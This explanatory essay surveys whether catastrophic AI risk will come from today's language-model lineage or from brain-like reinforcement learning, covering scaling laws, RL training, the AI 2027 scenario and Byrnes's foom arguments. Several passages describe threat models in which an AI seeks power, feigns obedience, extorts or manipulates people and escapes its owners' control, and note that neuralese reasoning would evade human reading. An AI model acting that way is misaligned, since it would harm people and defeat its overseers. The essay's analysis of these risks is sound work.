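# Whether catastrophic risk from advanced AI will come from the line of research behind today's systems

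## What the question asks, and what counts as the same line of research

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Companies refine these models by reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal, and run them as chatbots or as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Many researchers believe that some future AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether that AI will descend from today's language models or come from a different approach, and about how much the difference matters. They disagree partly over facts about learning and intelligence, and partly because they define "today's approach" differently.

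### Misuse and loss of control

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use "catastrophe" to mean an event with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. They reserve "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. They list four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. Races and careless organisations matter here mostly because they make malicious use and rogue AIs more likely.

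Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe. The standard worry is a biological or chemical attack. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, and an AI with expert knowledge might let a similar group do far worse. The AI need not be a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

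Loss of control is a catastrophe in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. An AI might pursue a badly specified objective to an extreme, seek power because power helps with almost any goal, or appear obedient when it is not.

Misuse requires only that the AI supply what the attackers lack, whereas loss of control requires it to act competently on its own and withstand attempts to correct it. Someone can therefore expect misuse from today's models and loss of control from some later invention without contradiction.

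### How a present system is made

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a vast body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the network guess each token from the ones before it. The network is usually a transformer, a design in which the processing at each point in a text can draw on every earlier point. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights or parameters. For each position *t* the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

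loss = − Σ log *p*(token *t* | all tokens before *t*).

The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the token that the human author wrote. Pretraining is thus a form of imitation learning, in which the network learns to produce what people wrote.

A pretrained network continues documents, and it may continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers use human feedback to make it useful. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying far from the pretrained model. What the model can learn at this stage therefore depends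 on which answers people prefer.

The next stage, RL with verifiable rewards, replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model attempts a proof or a program many times, writing out its reasoning as it goes, and a proof checker or a set of software tests marks each attempt. Training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model the steps, so it can find methods that no person wrote down, though it starts from what it learned in pretraining. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a paper largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, report that the later stages of training, often with synthetic RL tasks, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in computation used.

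Developers then freeze the weights and release the model. Its abilities still depend on how they run it. They can let it reason longer before it answers and give it tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter and a file for notes. In an agent, the model writes a command, software runs it, and the result goes into the context window, which is the text the model can read at one time. The model reads the result and writes the next command. Its memory of the work consists of text in that window or in files, and its weights do not change.

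### Descent as a matter of degree

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), arranges the history of these methods as an evolutionary tree.

| Date | Landmark | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Computation by many simple connected units |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Layers of units between input and output |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Practical training of networks with many layers |
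| 2017 | Transformer, LLM | The architecture of today's language models |
| 2022 | Human feedback, chatbots | Models that answer requests |
| 2024 | Chain of thought | Models that reason in writing and spend more computation on a question |

All current chatbots share a recent common ancestor on this tree, but their common ancestor with the other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron is remote. Alexander is answering people who say that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a capable person can. They conclude that the danger is far off because AGI needs a "new paradigm", or basic recipe. He asks how new the recipe would have to be, and uses the gaps between past landmarks to argue that even a large change could arrive within years. Two well-known sceptics of language models, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, place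 the first AGIs at different points on the tree. LeCun thinks they may still belong to deep learning but will not be language models, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

Lines of research in engineering don't separate neatly, because designers borrow from one for another. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, said on the Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 211*) that the system that reaches AGI may well be a hybrid, and that what matters is whether language models are its hub or support some other hub. Architecture and training can also vary independently. A transformer could learn from something other than text, and another kind of network could learn from text just as today's models do.

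In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, sorted the possibilities differently. He labeled the possible designs for transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world, A to F. A and B are LLMs. C is a broader class that includes, he wrote, "lots of possibilities that have never occurred to me". D and E lie outside C. His remarks suggest that the dividing line is the use of deep neural networks, since he bet on E and, in his view, brains contain neural nets but not "deep" ones. He gave F negligible weight.

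His "LLM plateau-ist" expects A and B, and usually C, to stall before they become transformative. In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau", pointing out that chess engines keep getting stronger and no one expects them to take over the world. He meant to describe the view that language models may keep improving at many things while remaining bad at others that are indispensable.

A system's letter may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Byrnes is most concerned about systems that use model-based RL, which learn a model of how the world responds to actions and use it to plan how to get reward. He notes in a footnote that such a system could fall under C, D or E, and he thinks it makes little difference to safety which. Two systems might therefore be similar in design but very different in how dangerous they are, or the reverse.

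Genewein and colleagues distinguish *evolutions* of the present recipe from *paradigm shifts*. They report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe is not enough for human-level AGI. They classify the missing pieces that a large research community is already pursuing with frontier-scale models as evolutions: much longer working memory, learning that continues after training, and sound decisions in interactive environments. A paradigm shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure. Their examples include pretraining based on RL, explicit world models, and hardware that imitates spiking neurons. They consider shifts nearly impossible to forecast, and think one would most likely come once evolution of the present recipe reached its limit.

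The border between a shift and an evolution is not sharp. It depends partly on how many people are working on an idea, so an idea that counts as a shift today becomes part of the evolution once the large laboratories take it up. The paper also discusses Mamba and S4, two architectures that could replace the transformer's way of handling long texts, as part of the evolution. A language model built on Mamba would therefore belong to the same paradigm for Genewein and colleagues, but would fall outside the transformer branch on Alexander's tree.

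### A worked example

A transformer could keep updating its own weights as it works, which is called continual learning, and could learn mainly by trial and error. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant to contrast continual learning with current practice. Today the developer trains the assistant, freezes it, evaluates it, and lets people use the frozen version for months. With continual learning, training and use become one process, and the system people use drifts away from the one evaluators tested.

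How to class such a system depends on something the description leaves open, namely where its weights start.

| Scheme | Starts as an LLM that has learned from human text | Starts from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of descent | A new twig on the chatbot branch | A separate branch from the transformer of 2017 |
| Letters A to F | Probably C | C or D; not E, because it is a deep network |
| Evolution or shift | Evolution | Probably a shift, because RL has taken over pretraining |

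The letters in the table are inferences, since Byrnes did not classify this system himself. Today's AI industry could reach the version that starts from human text in small steps, as RL takes up a growing share of training. The version that starts from random weights could use the same chips and most of the same code, but it would have learned nothing by imitating people.

Researchers also disagree about how big a step continual learning is. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not build on them, because it processes the books afresh for each token with the same frozen weights and has too few processing steps to work up from matrices to eigenvectors.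 A human student can do so because her brain changes as she studies. One commenter replied that a model can write explanations suited to itself and reuse its internal representations of them, so a long context might substitute for changed weights. Nobody has run the experiment, and Byrnes's prediction rests on an argument about architecture and on reports that current models do worse on unfamiliar and tangled material.

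*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines the two kinds of memory, treating the weights as slow memory and an optimised context as fast memory, and training both. On reasoning tasks, the method needed as little as a third of the data that RL on the weights alone required, and the trained model stayed closer to the original, so it forgot less. Results like this support calling continual learning an evolution, in the sense that people working on LLMs are making progress on it, but they do not settle whether that progress leads to what Byrnes calls "real" continual learning. When a commenter brought up another new method, which converts a document directly into a small update to a model's weights, Byrnes answered that it did not qualify.

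### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about which line of research will lead to catastrophic AI risk often mix three separate questions: which line will reach dangerous ability first, which carries the greatest danger, and whether the answer should change what anyone does now.

In a public debate in 2023, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. That statement mentions neither a technique nor a date, and Byrnes complained in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that all four speakers kept drifting from it to the prospects of language models, timing and policy. By Byrnes's account, Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might come in 5 to 20 years, in large part because of language models. LeCun accepted similar dates for human-level AI but expected it to come from other research,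 including his own, and trusted people to make it safe. Mitchell shared LeCun's doubts about language models but thought his programme would fail too, and she saw no existential threat in the foreseeable future.

The first line of research to produce transformative AI is not necessarily the most dangerous. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he would worry slightly less if he believed plain language models were sufficient for transformative AI, because he thinks heavier use of reinforcement learning generally makes a system harder to keep safe. A less dangerous line could still do the most harm if it produced transformative AI years earlier, before anyone had prepared.

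What to do now is a separate question, and the route to advanced AI can matter much more for some decisions than for others. Byrnes judged that a pause on very large training runs would probably help if transformative AI were going to be an LLM, but would probably backfire if it lay outside category C, because researchers might turn from scaling to searching for better algorithms. He thought other measures, such as teaching AI researchers about the risks, were worth taking in either case.

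Most people in the dispute hold one of four positions, or a blend of them:

- Dangerous AI will descend from today's language models, through scaling (more computation, data and parameters on much the same recipe), more reinforcement learning, and additions that leave the core recognisable.
- Dangerous AI will be of a different kind, built on learning principles like those of the human brain, with RL and planning at its centre.
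- Today's approach falls well short of general intelligence and no replacement is close, so the danger is distant.
- Any sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous however people built it, so the case for concern does not depend on the route.

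## The case that dangerous AI will descend from today's language models

In November 2016, before the transformer existed, Paul Christiano published an essay on what he called "prosaic" AGI. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A prosaic AGI could replicate human behaviour without its builders needing any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. They would use existing methods with far more computation and a lot of tuning.

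He first argued that such a system is conceivable. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require people to understand how to think. He saw no convincing argument that such algorithms would fall short of AGI, and put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%.

He then argued that nobody would know how to align it. He expected developers to train it by RL, which needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate. An autonomous company trained by RL to maximise profit might sell cheaper goods, but it might also extort, manipulate and influence government policy, and its owners could lose control of it once it became more powerful than the law. Researchers in 2016 could already write code that might produce such a system with enough computing power, but no proposal for aligning it was close to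 that stage.

Christiano argued that if people can build AGI without any new insight into intelligence, building it may not give them the insight they need to align it. Access to the system might make safety researchers several times more efficient, but they would still need some idea of how to proceed. He concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

He also estimated the most that researchers can lose by starting before they know the design. If the most likely design has probability *p*, knowing the design in advance speeds up the work by at most a factor of 1/*p*. Researchers who bet on a design with a one-in-four chance are at least a quarter as productive as those who know the design. If AGI comes soon, it is more likely to be prosaic, because researchers will have had less time to find another approach.

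The essay is about what to prioritize, and its argument doesn't depend on the current line of research being likely to succeed. Someone who gives prosaic AGI a one-in-ten chance can accept all of it. Predicting success requires evidence that the same methods keep producing more capable systems, and scaling laws have been a large part of that evidence since 2020.

### Scaling laws and what they predict

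A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to the resources that went into training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss on text that the models had not seen. As long as the model's size suited the budget and there was enough text, the loss *L* followed a power law in the training computation *C*:

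*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

The value of the constant *C*₀ depends on how the text is split into tokens, so it has no deep meaning. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times more computation.

Those returns look poor, but they were very regular. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of computation, and the shape of the network hardly affected it, so a company could estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

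The 2020 paper's advice on how to divide computation between model size and training text was wrong. For ten times the computation, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. The earlier team had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the weights change during training, for both long and short runs. They therefore overestimated the loss that a properly tuned short run would reach, which skewed their advice towards large models.

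Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed budget, and developers train some small models on far more tokens than it recommends because small models are cheap to run.

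The 2022 formula separates what scaling can reduce from what it cannot:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. *E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because what a person will write next is not fully predictable.

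Nobody has derived these formulas from accepted first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one range to another. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off. They calculated that two of their equations would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take about a factor of ten.

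A lower loss does not show which abilities will appear, or when. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill, so a model could become much better at proofs while its loss barely moved. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a falling loss would bring better performance on useful tasks. They also noted that if a string of random tokens were added to every text, the loss would rise by a constant amount. Each later improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the total, although the model would be learning just as much. An 11% fall might therefore reflect a large gain in ability or a trivial one.

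Researchers have to learn how loss relates to ability by observing what models can do as they grow. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give one such record in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. They still call the relationship between loss, test scores and general intelligence unclear. They also discuss the sudden jumps in ability that some researchers have reported in larger models. Other researchers found that these jumps become smooth curves when models are scored on the probability they gave to the right answer, instead of on whether their answer was right or wrong.

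### Reinforcement learning and agents

From 2024, companies could also use computation productively for reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, though most of what the models know still comes from pretraining. Developers also got more out of a network without enlarging it by having it reason longer before each answer.

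Agents improved a great deal because of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human professional would need. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and may since have begun to grow faster. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI feats from 2026 includes translating a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. An attacker could also use AI to find such flaws, which is why people who expect danger from this line of research think it could come before AGI.

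Genewein and colleagues also estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms do the same work with about a third of the computation. Together, these make "effective" computation grow about elevenfold a year, which the researchers round down to ten. They attribute most of the algorithmic gains to many small changes, and a smaller part to breakthroughs like the transformer. If so, a line of research that thousands of people are refining can improve quickly without a major breakthrough.

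Data may be the first input to run short. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality human text later this decade. They think models could instead learn from simulations and from their own attempts at tasks, although today's models can get worse when they train on text that other models wrote.

### The head start

Even if several approaches could lead to AGI, language models might get there first because they are so far ahead. By Sarma and colleagues' figures, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Transformer describes three of the best-funded alternatives, each of which has raised about $1 billion. World Labs and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs work on world models, which learn to predict how the world changes, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence uses RL without human data. The head of Odyssey,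 another world-model company, called today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. World models also need data such as first-person video of everyday chores, which is much harder to collect than text.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since some of the $300 billion pays for serving customers. But new ideas need computation too, which favours whoever already has the chips. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026) that researchers have to test an algorithm at a reasonable scale before they can tell whether it works.

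Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon strengthen the argument. According to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five he had predicted earlier that year. If he is right, a company that does not yet have a product has very little time to catch up. But in a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The transformer is only nine years old, so two decades would be ample time for something to replace it.

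Many people expect AGI soon because they expect language models to reach it, so citing their forecasts as separate evidence that language models will do so would be circular. Sarma and colleagues see a similar problem with investment. The firms that invest most also tend to make the boldest predictions, and they may be spending partly out of fear that a competitor will get there first.

Language models' lead also comes partly from the companies developing them, not just from the method. These companies could use much of what they have built, including data centres and engineering teams, for a different method if language models stopped improving.

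### What happens if scaling stalls

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that the large laboratories will not risk a new method while adding computation to language models still produces results. If that ever stops, he expects a few months of confusion in which they try the alternatives they already have, until one works and scaling continues from where it left off. Researchers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, whereas a new method would start at today's scale.

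Alexander estimates how soon a new method might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *n* years will probably last about *n* more. In its simplest form, the chance of waiting at least another *t* years is *n*/(*n* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of something equally important within nine years, and a 25% chance within three (1 − 9/12). Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is 25% within about five years.

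The rule is based only on the age of the last advance. Alexander expects progress to be faster than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI can increasingly help them. One could equally worry that the easy ideas are gone, but he replies that fields usually attract enough new researchers to make up for it.

His claim that scaling would resume within months is shakier. It assumes that one of the existing ideas is right, and that it runs well on existing chips and with data that companies can get. World models might not meet the last condition, because they need a lot of first-person video. Even if Alexander is right, most of his argument is about when AGI will arrive. It gives a reason to expect AGI soon whether or not language models become AGI, but the system that does could be a new kind of AI that shares little with language models beyond its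 hardware. His argument supports descent from language models only to the extent that the new method builds on the old one, as RL with verifiable rewards did.

### Changes from within

People who expect dangerous AI to come from today's line of research generally expect that line to change. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the company's research. The scenario attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms, and it includes in that category changes as large as the move from game-playing RL agents to language models. It is therefore a poor fit for the "scaling maximalist" view, on which better algorithms matter little compared with more computation, though Sarma and colleagues present it as the fullest statement of that view.

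In the story, OpenBrain's January 2027 model never finishes training, because the company updates the model's weights every day. In March, thousands of copies of that model help invent a new form of memory and reasoning called "neuralese". When a present-day model needs many steps of reasoning, it must write its intermediate thoughts as tokens and read them back. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. The network's internal state at each step consists of thousands of numbers. Neuralese would feed that state directly back into the network, which could carry over a thousand times more information than a token. The model's long-term memory would also consist of such numbers instead of written notes.

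Researchers at Meta published a version of this idea in 2024, but the 2025 scenario says no leading company was known to have used it in its main models. It suggests a practical reason. During pretraining, a transformer can learn from all the words of a sentence at once, because the text is already there. With neuralese, each step would depend on internal states that the network has not yet computed, so training would have to go word by word. The change would also make the system harder to supervise, because people can read written reasoning but not lists of numbers.

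OpenBrain's new system would still be a large neural network that first learned from human text, so by most definitions it would descend from today's models. The dates are the least secure part of the scenario. When the writers published it, they called 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

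Hassabis is less sure that the main ideas already exist. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", and that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. He told Kantrowitz (2026), a technology journalist, that nobody had yet solved continual learning.

In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, a recorded interview, Hassabis said he was "pretty sure" that the main components of today's systems would be part of the final design, and that he could not imagine them being a dead end. His estimate therefore should not be read as even odds against language models, since the missing ideas would be added to what already works. If continual learning is one of those ideas, and developers add it to a language model, the resulting AGI would count as a descendant of today's models. However, Hassabis runs a company that has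 bet heavily on this outcome.

### Whether a model can outgrow human text

A common objection is that a system trained to predict human writing cannot know more than the humans who wrote it. The 2022 formula seems to support this. A model that reached the floor *E* would give every possible next word the exact probability it has in human writing. Text generated by drawing words at those probabilities would be typical human text, mistakes included.

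Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, makes a related complaint in Transformer. He compares a language model to a very dense net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has holes. He believes that a model with fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but can't produce truly new ideas.

Part of the reply is that predicting what many different people write is harder than writing as any one of them. A model that predicts the next word of a chemistry paper, a legal brief and a Hungarian novel needs more knowledge than any of their authors had. That makes it broader than any one person, though not necessarily better than the best expert in each field.

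The argument depends mainly on what happens after pretraining. *AI 2027* describes iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers start with a model, M₀, and use much more computation than usual on each problem. They let the model think for longer, run many copies and keep only the best answers. The resulting system, Amp(M₀), performs better than M₀ alone. Developers then train a new model, M₁, to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process with M₁. Each new model imitates an improved version of the previous one, so human performance no longer limits the results.

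AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became superhuman in this way. It searched through possible moves and played against itself, and training taught its network to reach the results of the search more directly. Language models have since gone beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, where Genewein and colleagues cite an AI proof about the equations of fluid flow. The objection is therefore false in its strong form, which holds that a model can never go beyond what people already know.

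It still has some force where nobody can check the answers automatically. A program can determine who won a game of Go or whether a formal proof is valid, but no program can certify a business strategy or a choice of research topic. *AI 2027* assumes that by early 2027 models will judge such work well enough to train on their own judgments. If they judge it poorly, each round of training will teach the next model to produce whatever they rate highly, and its scores will keep rising without its work improving.

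## The case that it will come from a different, brain-like kind of AI

Steven Byrnes thinks the first superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual field, will owe more to methods like AlphaGo's than to language models. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by planning ahead and playing against itself. Byrnes made the case in June 2025 in two essays, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, and "doom" is the human extinction that might follow. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance instead expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence.

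Byrnes calls the system he expects "brain-like AGI". It would use the learning principles of the human brain, but it would not be a copy of anyone's brain and need not have human drives. He classes it as a form of model-based reinforcement learning, the kind of system that worries him most. In its "actor-critic" design, the actor proposes plans and the critic estimates how much reward each would bring. The programmers write a reward function that supplies the actual reward, and the system corrects the critic when its estimates are wrong. The most similar existing system is MuZero, a game-playing program DeepMind published in 2019. Nobody knows how to build the full system. Byrnes studies it as a threat and hopes nobody finds out how to build it before there is a plan for making it safe.

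### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as about 100 million repeats of a similar unit, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He believes it starts out as a single, nearly blank learning algorithm that learns vision, language, movement and reasoning. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small, and that design changed little between our ape ancestors and us. Yet people with that brain invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that there must be a fairly compact learning method that can do all this, which he calls the "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

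Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software that did everything the cortex does, but the existing simulations are rudimentary. Byrnes concludes that no one has yet discovered the cortex's method. He thinks language models lack it, and that companies compensate with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

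Robotics is an example of how different Byrnes expects the new method to be. He thinks neither engineers nor AI systems would need to develop control software for each new robot, because a brain-like AGI would improve within hours of taking the controls, as a person does with an unfamiliar robot. An economist might instead expect engineers to develop that software, and someone who expects AGI from language models might expect AI systems to do it.

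A commenter on the essay doubted that the cortex holds any such secret. He quoted Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, who wrote that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well and none performs much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. However, those alternatives are all language models that learned from human text, so their similar results are weak evidence about a system that learns mainly from reward and planning.

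The brain proves that a physical system can do what people do, but leaves open whether the missing ingredient is a single compact idea and whether anyone is close to finding it.

### What imitation contributes

Byrnes believes language models will never become superintelligent. He says he won't argue for that belief in these essays, but he does explain how he thinks the models differ from brains. In pretraining, the adjustment that makes a network better at predicting the word a person wrote in some context also makes it produce that word there. In a brain, learning to predict speech isn't enough to produce it, because hearing a sentence improves a listener's predictions of sounds, while speaking requires commands to the larynx. People copy one another because they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

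In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes tries to measure how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. He compares the model's chance *p* of completing a task before and after each stage of training:

gain in bits = log₂(*p* after / *p* before)

In his invented example, an untrained network has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success, imitation raises it to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. Imitation therefore contributes about 322 bits and RL about 10, and he considers RL's contribution large but imitation's far larger.

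Ten bits can still separate a useless system from a useful one. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If RL raises the rate to 95% per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes uses a similar example to explain why he doubts the claim by Liu and colleagues (2025) that RL had given models entirely new ways of solving problems. Yue and colleagues (2025) had found that models without this RL could usually solve the same problems given enough tries. Both teams used models that are now out of date, and Byrnes warns against relying on either study.

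The number of bits is also a poor measure of importance. One commenter pointed out that the name of a bakery's best-known pastry takes up information in the network but matters far less to safety than the model's goals or general habits of reasoning, which might take up very little. Byrnes broadly agreed. So even if imitation supplies most of the information, RL could still supply most of what makes a model dangerous.

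### From irrelevant to superintelligent

Imitation gives a language model human-level knowledge early, but Byrnes thinks it also imposes a ceiling. He expects a brain-like AGI to begin slowly and have no ceiling. His example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go without studying any human games. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman took very little more. Children can also create what nobody has shown them. Those who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

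The brain-like approach could look like a minor research topic until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. To attract attention, it would have to do things that language models can't, which would already require language and real understanding. Every obstacle to superintelligence that Byrnes can think of would also keep the system from reaching that point. Once it did, developers could add neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn.

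| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate in June 2025 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card | Large data centres for today's language models |
| Research needed from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years | Millions of person-years, on his reading of *AI 2027* |
| Time that this takes | 0 to 2 years | |
| Arrival | Probably in 5 to 25 years | |

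Byrnes bases the hardware estimate on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he does not defend it in the essay. He also puts it as a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². One commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, about fifteen times more, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. Thousands of groups could afford a training run even at that price, which is one reason Byrnes expects little from regulation aimed at giant data centres.

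The lower limit of zero years allows for a single training run that passes through both stages within a week. He expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone releases the system as a product, in a world otherwise much like today's. The system would not have to improve its own design first, although it does in older versions of the foom story.

He calls the arrival date a guess. LLMs went from the first models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and 25 years is not long for a hard scientific problem. One commenter objected that people expect AGI soon only because language models have done so well. If those models fall short, the commenter argued, neuroscience's long failure to find the brain's algorithm gives no reason to expect AGI within a decade. A second commenter replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime, and that the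 price should fall to about $30,000 within five years. Even so, the second commenter gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if current progress fizzled.

### Would someone already have found it?

Byrnes associates Paul Christiano with the objection that, with so much money at stake, someone should already have found a far better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely leap forward because of an idea that people could have had years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. A simple idea can also be very hard to find. For decades, he says, researchers were confused about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others gave them an elegant framework.

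He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Money and talent don't guarantee quick discovery. Byrnes expects language models to be only a handy research tool in the search for the next method. That is harder to assume now that they have produced new mathematics, such as a result on the unit distance conjecture in geometry. In the comments under his 2026 essay on imitation, he replies that mathematicians can quickly understand such results using existing concepts.

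His examples show only that such oversights happen. His main evidence is the brain, which is much stronger evidence that a better method exists than that someone will find it within 25 years.

### Would takeoff be slower?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply. He accepts that a new method might replace language models, but he expects a slower takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. His reason is that developers usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He expects a less efficient system, trained on a much larger cluster, to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. Someone could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, but getting from there to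 today's systems took years.

Greenblatt also questions the lesson of AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and earlier ones played well using human games and rules of thumb. He estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's computation raised its play by 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured against the spread of human players. Going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above, would then take about 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI that matches the best humans more generally, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same improvement would then take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000, times more computation.

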